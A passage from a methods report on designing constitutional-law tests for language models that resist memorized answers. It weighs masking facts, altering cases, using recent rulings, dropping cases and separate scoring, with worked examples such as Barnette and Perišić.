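Some cases, most often landmark ones, will fail the recognition tests however carefully a test maker masks them. The test maker then has five choices, and most tests will need more than one.

| Choice | What it gains | What it loses | When it is the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the facts more generally | The ruling can still serve as the answer key | Details that the answer may depend on | The detail that identifies the case has no legal weight |
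| Change the facts | The remembered result no longer settles the answer | The ruling as an answer key | Qualified lawyers are available and the law gives a clear answer |
| Use a recent decision instead | The model cannot recall the ruling | Landmark questions, and the item's long-term value | The test will run soon, on models with known cutoffs |
| Drop the case | Fewer remembered answers in the score | Coverage of that legal question | Other cases in the test raise the same question |
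| Keep it and report its score separately | Coverage of that legal question | Evidence that right answers came from applying the law | No other case can replace it |

### Describing the facts more generally

In the flag-salute cases, the pupils' religion is a strong clue. An item that asks for today's law can omit it, because the U.S. Supreme Court said in *Barnette* that its decision did not depend on why the pupils refused. "They refused because they believed their scripture forbade it" can become "they refused because they disagreed with it" without changing the answer. The same edit would ruin an item that asks how the Court should have decided *Gobitis* in 1940, because that dispute was about a religious exemption.

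A model will probably still recognize a flag salute without the religion. The table shows what happens if the test maker keeps going.

| Wording | What the reader can no longer tell |
|---|---|
| A public school expelled two pupils who refused to salute the national flag. | Why they refused |
| A public school expelled two pupils who refused to take part in a patriotic activity. | Whether the activity made them declare a belief |
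| A public institution excluded two students who refused, for reasons of conscience, to take part in a compulsory activity. | Whether they had to attend the institution at all |
| The government penalized two people for refusing to do something. | Which right is at stake |

The second version already has no clear answer, because "a patriotic activity" could mean either a lesson or a declaration of belief. In *Barnette*, the Court accepted that a state may require lessons in history and civil liberties that inspire love of country, but it objected to making pupils declare a belief.

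The third version also describes *Hamilton v. Regents* (1934), which had the opposite result. The Court let a state university require military training, even for students who objected on grounds of conscience, because nobody had forced them to enrol. The fourth version contains as little information as the one-sentence summaries that finance researchers made from company news.

To find out whether the wording is too general, the test maker can give the item to a lawyer who hasn't seen the original. If the lawyer has to ask for a fact before answering, the test maker should put that fact back in. In landmark cases, the missing fact will often be the one that identifies the case.

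### Changing the facts

The test maker can instead leave the case recognizable and change a fact that matters, as in the reversed-fact test, but keep the changed case as a permanent test item. *Hamilton* suggests one possible change:

> A public college offers evening courses to adults, and nobody has to enrol. Every student must salute the national flag before class. The college excluded two students who refused. Did the exclusion violate the US Constitution as courts interpret it today?

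Neither old ruling settles this question. A lawyer could argue that *Barnette* controls because the college makes students declare a belief, or that *Hamilton* does because the students were free to stay away. The argument for *Barnette* seems stronger, since the Court also based *Hamilton* on the state's power to raise a militia, which has nothing to do with saluting a flag. But this is still only a legal argument, and the answer key has to come from a ruling.

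Lawyers have to supply the answer key, as they do for reversed-fact items, because no program can calculate the answers as one did for the synthetic tax set SARA+. If the lawyers disagree about the evening-college item, the test maker can add facts until they agree, or drop the item.

### How far one altered case departs from the real one

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested GPT-4o on an altered version of a real war-crimes appeal. They took the experiment from *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, in which Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave the case to 31 US federal judges.

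The defendant, a general who headed his country's army, supplied ammunition, fuel and other support to an armed group in neighbouring Bosnia, knowing that it was committing war crimes. A trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting those crimes. He did not direct his help specifically at the crimes, and the only dispute on appeal is whether the law also requires this.

The researchers varied whether the general was an unrepentant Serb or a regretful Croat, and whether an earlier ruling required specific direction or rejected that requirement.

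The table compares *Prosecutor v. Perišić*, a case from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), with the two versions based on it in the *Online Appendix* to the judges' experiment. The real details come from the ICTY's *Case Information Sheet* and its press release on the appeal.

| Detail | Real case | Serbian version | Croatian version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant | Momčilo Perišić | Borislav Vuković | Ante Horvat |
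| Date of birth | 22 May 1944 | 22 May 1944 | 22 May 1944 |
| Birthplace | Koštunići, Serbia | Koštunići, Serbia | Skradin, Croatia |
| Army | Yugoslav | Yugoslav | Croatian |
| Became its chief of staff | 26 August 1993 | 26 August 1993 | 26 August 1993 |
| Towns attacked | Sarajevo and Srebrenica | Sarajevo and Vlasenica | Mostar and Ahmići |
| Trial judgment | 6 September 2011 | 7 January 2014 | 7 January 2014 |
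| Sentence at trial | 27 years | 27 years | 27 years |

The Serbian version changes only the name, one town and the date of the judgment, and the birth date and birthplace alone would identify Perišić. This mattered little with judges who did not know the tribunal's law and had instructions not to look anything up. The masking would work poorly for a language model, which may have learned these details in training.

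Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020) were more careful with the earlier rulings in a later version of the experiment, with 299 judges in seven countries, reported in *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging Around the World?* One of those rulings had rejected the legal reasoning behind Perišić's acquittal, so the researchers edited it to hide that the acquittal existed. Anyone who gives a model real precedents should check whether any of them refer to the masked case.

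Despite the weak disguise, the design gives some protection against recall. The real tribunal acquitted Perišić on appeal, so a model that repeated this result would acquit the general whichever earlier ruling it read. But the earlier ruling strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, while the general's attitude did not. This is good evidence that the model used the material in front of it, although memory may still have contributed to acquittals in the version where the precedent also favoured acquittal.

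Posner and Saran could compare GPT-4o's answers across versions of the case without deciding which answers were correct. A constitutional test that marks answers right or wrong needs an answer key, and this case would be a poor source of one because the federal judges disagreed about the outcome. Eleven of them received the version with the Croatian general and the ruling that rejected his legal argument. Four upheld the conviction and seven reversed it, though one of the seven wrote reasons for upholding it and had probably entered the wrong answer.

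A model's score can also depend on which experts write the answer key. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the same case to 91 law students. The precedent affected the students' decisions and the general's character did not, while the reverse was true of the judges. GPT-4o resembled the students, so it would probably have scored better against a key written by students than against one written by the judges.

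The judges had less than an hour and worked with unfamiliar law. One wrote only that there was not enough time to form a judgment. Lawyers who write an answer key for a constitutional test should have as long as they need. Human judges were also inconsistent and sometimes made legal errors in another of Posner's experiments, which asked which jurisdiction's law applies to a dispute (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, 2026). This is another reason to ask more than one lawyer.

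### Replacing the case with a recent decision

A model cannot remember a ruling issued after its knowledge cutoff, and the real court's decision can still serve as the answer key. Raina and colleagues used such rulings after early experiments showed that models had memorized European human rights cases, especially popular ones. They collected 30 freedom-of-expression judgments published from April 2025 onward and asked GPT-5.4 whether the Court had found a violation.

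But GPT-5.4 has a cutoff of 31 August 2025, so about half of the cases could have been in its training data. Raina and colleagues expect little memorization, because these judgments are recent and few people have discussed them. That is plausible, but the facts they gave the model included details such as lawyers' names, prisons and exact dates, so it could have recognized a judgment it had seen.

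Recency also did nothing about lucky guesses. The study reports scores for 22 of the cases, under three sets of instructions:

| Method | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with basic instructions | 18 of 22 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 with an expert's step-by-step method | 17 of 22 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 with a method drawn from the Court's official guide | 17 of 22 | 0.77 |
| Always answering "violation" | 17 of 22 | 0.77 |

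The best result beat the constant answer by one case. With so few cases, 18 correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy of about 61% to 93%, so the study does not show whether the model did better than the constant answer.

Reporting accuracy separately for each outcome would make this easier to see. Always answering "violation" gets all 17 violations right and none of the other five cases, so accuracy averages 50% across the two outcomes. A test maker with more cases to choose from can also pick equal numbers of each outcome.

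Correct answers were also a poor indicator of the quality of the reasoning. Three law students compared the model's analysis with the Court's and rated the model's thoroughness from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.27 when the model's answer matched the ruling and 4.20 when it did not.

The US Supreme Court's latest term shows another way a model can be right without applying the law. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 to predict every argued case from the term that began in October 2025. All four came out before the term began, so they could not have learned the rulings in training.

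The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well. However, much of their accuracy on individual justices' votes reflected the justices' usual ideological alignments rather than analysis of the case. They also predicted too many ideological splits, particularly in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow, often technical grounds.

Accuracy on votes can be especially misleading. If the Court rules 5–4 and a model's only error is the vote of one justice in the majority, it scores 89% on votes but names the wrong winner. Predicting winners also has a high base rate. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, puts the petitioner's historical success rate at 66% or more. At a rate of 66%, always choosing the petitioner would be right in about 37 of the term's 56 signed decisions.

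A model may also have learned what experts expected. Feldman mentions *Trump v. Barbara*, the case on the president's attempt to restrict birthright citizenship. Before the argument, a Washington Post analysis gave the administration very little chance of winning, and it lost. A model trained on that analysis could give the right answer without having seen the ruling or reasoned about the Constitution. This may be a common problem. *An Unsurprising Term from an Unsurprising Court* (Nielson, 2026) reports that the Court decided almost every case that term as most observers predicted.

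Asking what the Constitution requires, rather than how the justices will vote, should reduce the influence of ideology a little. Using recent lower-court decisions may help more. The National Law Review points out that there is a large public record of each Supreme Court justice's views and votes, but often a smaller one for lower-court judges. Lower courts also decide many more cases, which makes it easier to balance the outcomes.

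Recent decisions stop being safe test items when models with later training cutoffs appear. Gemini 4 Argon, with a cutoff of March 2026, could have learned some of the judgments that were safe for GPT-5.4. Raina and colleagues call the problem circular, because older cases are safe only with older models, and testing those no longer shows what the best systems can do.

Testing models on cases decided after their training cutoffs makes it harder to compare models over time. If each model gets its own set of fresh cases, a higher score may only mean that the newer cases were easier. It is fairer to test all the models on the same cases and count only those decided after the latest cutoff among the models. That may leave very few cases, so a test maker who relies on recent decisions has to keep collecting them.

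### How dropping cases changes the test

Dropping recognized cases removes some kinds of constitutional question much more than others. In the earlier example of 200 masked cases, the model recognized 34 of the 40 landmarks and 24 of the other cases. Dropping those 58 leaves 142 cases, only 6 of them landmarks, so the landmarks' share of the test falls from 20% to 4%.

Suppose the 200 cases cover these subjects. The numbers are again invented.

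| Subject | Cases at first | Dropped | Left | Share at first | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech and religion | 50 | 20 | 30 | 25% | 21% |
| Equal treatment | 30 | 14 | 16 | 15% | 11% |
| Powers of Congress and the president | 20 | 14 | 6 | 10% | 4% |
| Searches, arrests and trials | 100 | 10 | 90 | 50% | 63% |

The test now mostly covers criminal procedure. It has lost 14 of its 20 questions about the powers of Congress and the president, probably including *Youngstown*, the steel-mill case. It therefore provides very little evidence about whether an AI system would help a president exceed his powers.

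Removing the 58 cases also changes the score, even if the model answers nothing from memory. Suppose the model answers 80% of the speech and religion cases correctly, 70% of those on equal treatment, 50% of those on the powers of Congress and the president, and 90% of those on searches, arrests and trials. If these rates stay the same, the removal raises its overall score from 80.5% to 83.9%, because a smaller share of the remaining cases are of the kinds it often gets wrong.

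The test maker can correct this by giving each subject its original share of the total score, which brings the result back to 80.5%. But six cases on the powers of Congress and the president would then determine 10% of the score. One answer in that group would change the total by 1.7 points, compared with 0.5 when the group had 20 cases. Reweighting also cannot restore the legal questions that only the landmark cases raised.

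Testing several models increases the loss. If a second model also recognizes 58 cases, but only 40 of those are ones the first model recognized, the test maker has to drop 76 cases to test both models on the same set. Dropping only the cases that each model recognizes would keep more cases for each, but the models would then be tested on different sets.

It is therefore better to drop a recognizable case only when other cases in the test cover the same question. For example, a test with eight disputes about searching cars can omit the famous one, but it should keep its only case on whether the president may seize private property.

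### Keeping the case and reporting it separately

A test maker who keeps recognized cases should report the model's score on them separately. In the earlier example, the model scored 91% on the recognized cases and 74% on the others. The combined score of 79% alone would not show this difference, or that more than a quarter of the answers could have come from memory.

The 91% is still a useful estimate of how often the system reaches the accepted result when a dispute closely resembles a famous one, because the system will have the same memory when people use it. But it is weak evidence of how the system would handle a new dispute.

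Wrong answers in this group deserve particular attention. If a model recognizes *Barnette* but answers that a public school may force pupils to salute the flag, it has neither repeated the ruling nor applied current law. Someone should read its explanation to find out whether it confused *Barnette* with *Gobitis*, misread the item or rejected the rule.

The test maker has to sort the cases before seeing the legal answers, to avoid the temptation to move a case with an awkward result into the group that counts for less. For comparing models, a fixed list of landmark cases works better than each model's own recognition results, because it keeps the groups the same for every model.

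A good test can also use more than one case to check the rule from a landmark. For *Barnette*, it might include the original dispute in the separately scored group, a changed version whose answer lawyers have agreed on, and a recent, little-known case about forced speech. If the model gets only the original right, it may know the famous result without being able to apply the rule elsewhere.

### What a test report should disclose

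Readers need to know which of these choices the test maker made and the exact instructions the model received. For example, the last step of the expert's method in the study by Raina and colleagues is backwards as printed, because it has the model predict a violation if the restriction on speech was necessary in a democratic society. GPT-5.4 still matched the Court in 17 of 22 cases, so either it did not follow the instruction or the mistake is only in the published version. Readers can raise this question because the researchers printed their prompts.

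A report on a masked test should include:

- the number of cases at the start, and how many the test maker reworded, changed, replaced, dropped or kept for separate scoring, broken down by subject and by landmark status
- the original and masked texts, unless publishing them would expose someone or spoil the test for later models
- the exact prompts, the date of the test, and whether the model could search the web
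- the date of every ruling and each model's knowledge cutoff
- recognition rates after masking, for landmarks and other cases separately, along with the rate for control cases
- separate scores for recognized, unrecognized, changed and recent cases, with the number of cases and a 95% interval for each
- the score from always giving the most common answer
- for changed cases, who wrote the answer key, how often the lawyers agreed before discussing the case, and how many items the test maker dropped because they did not
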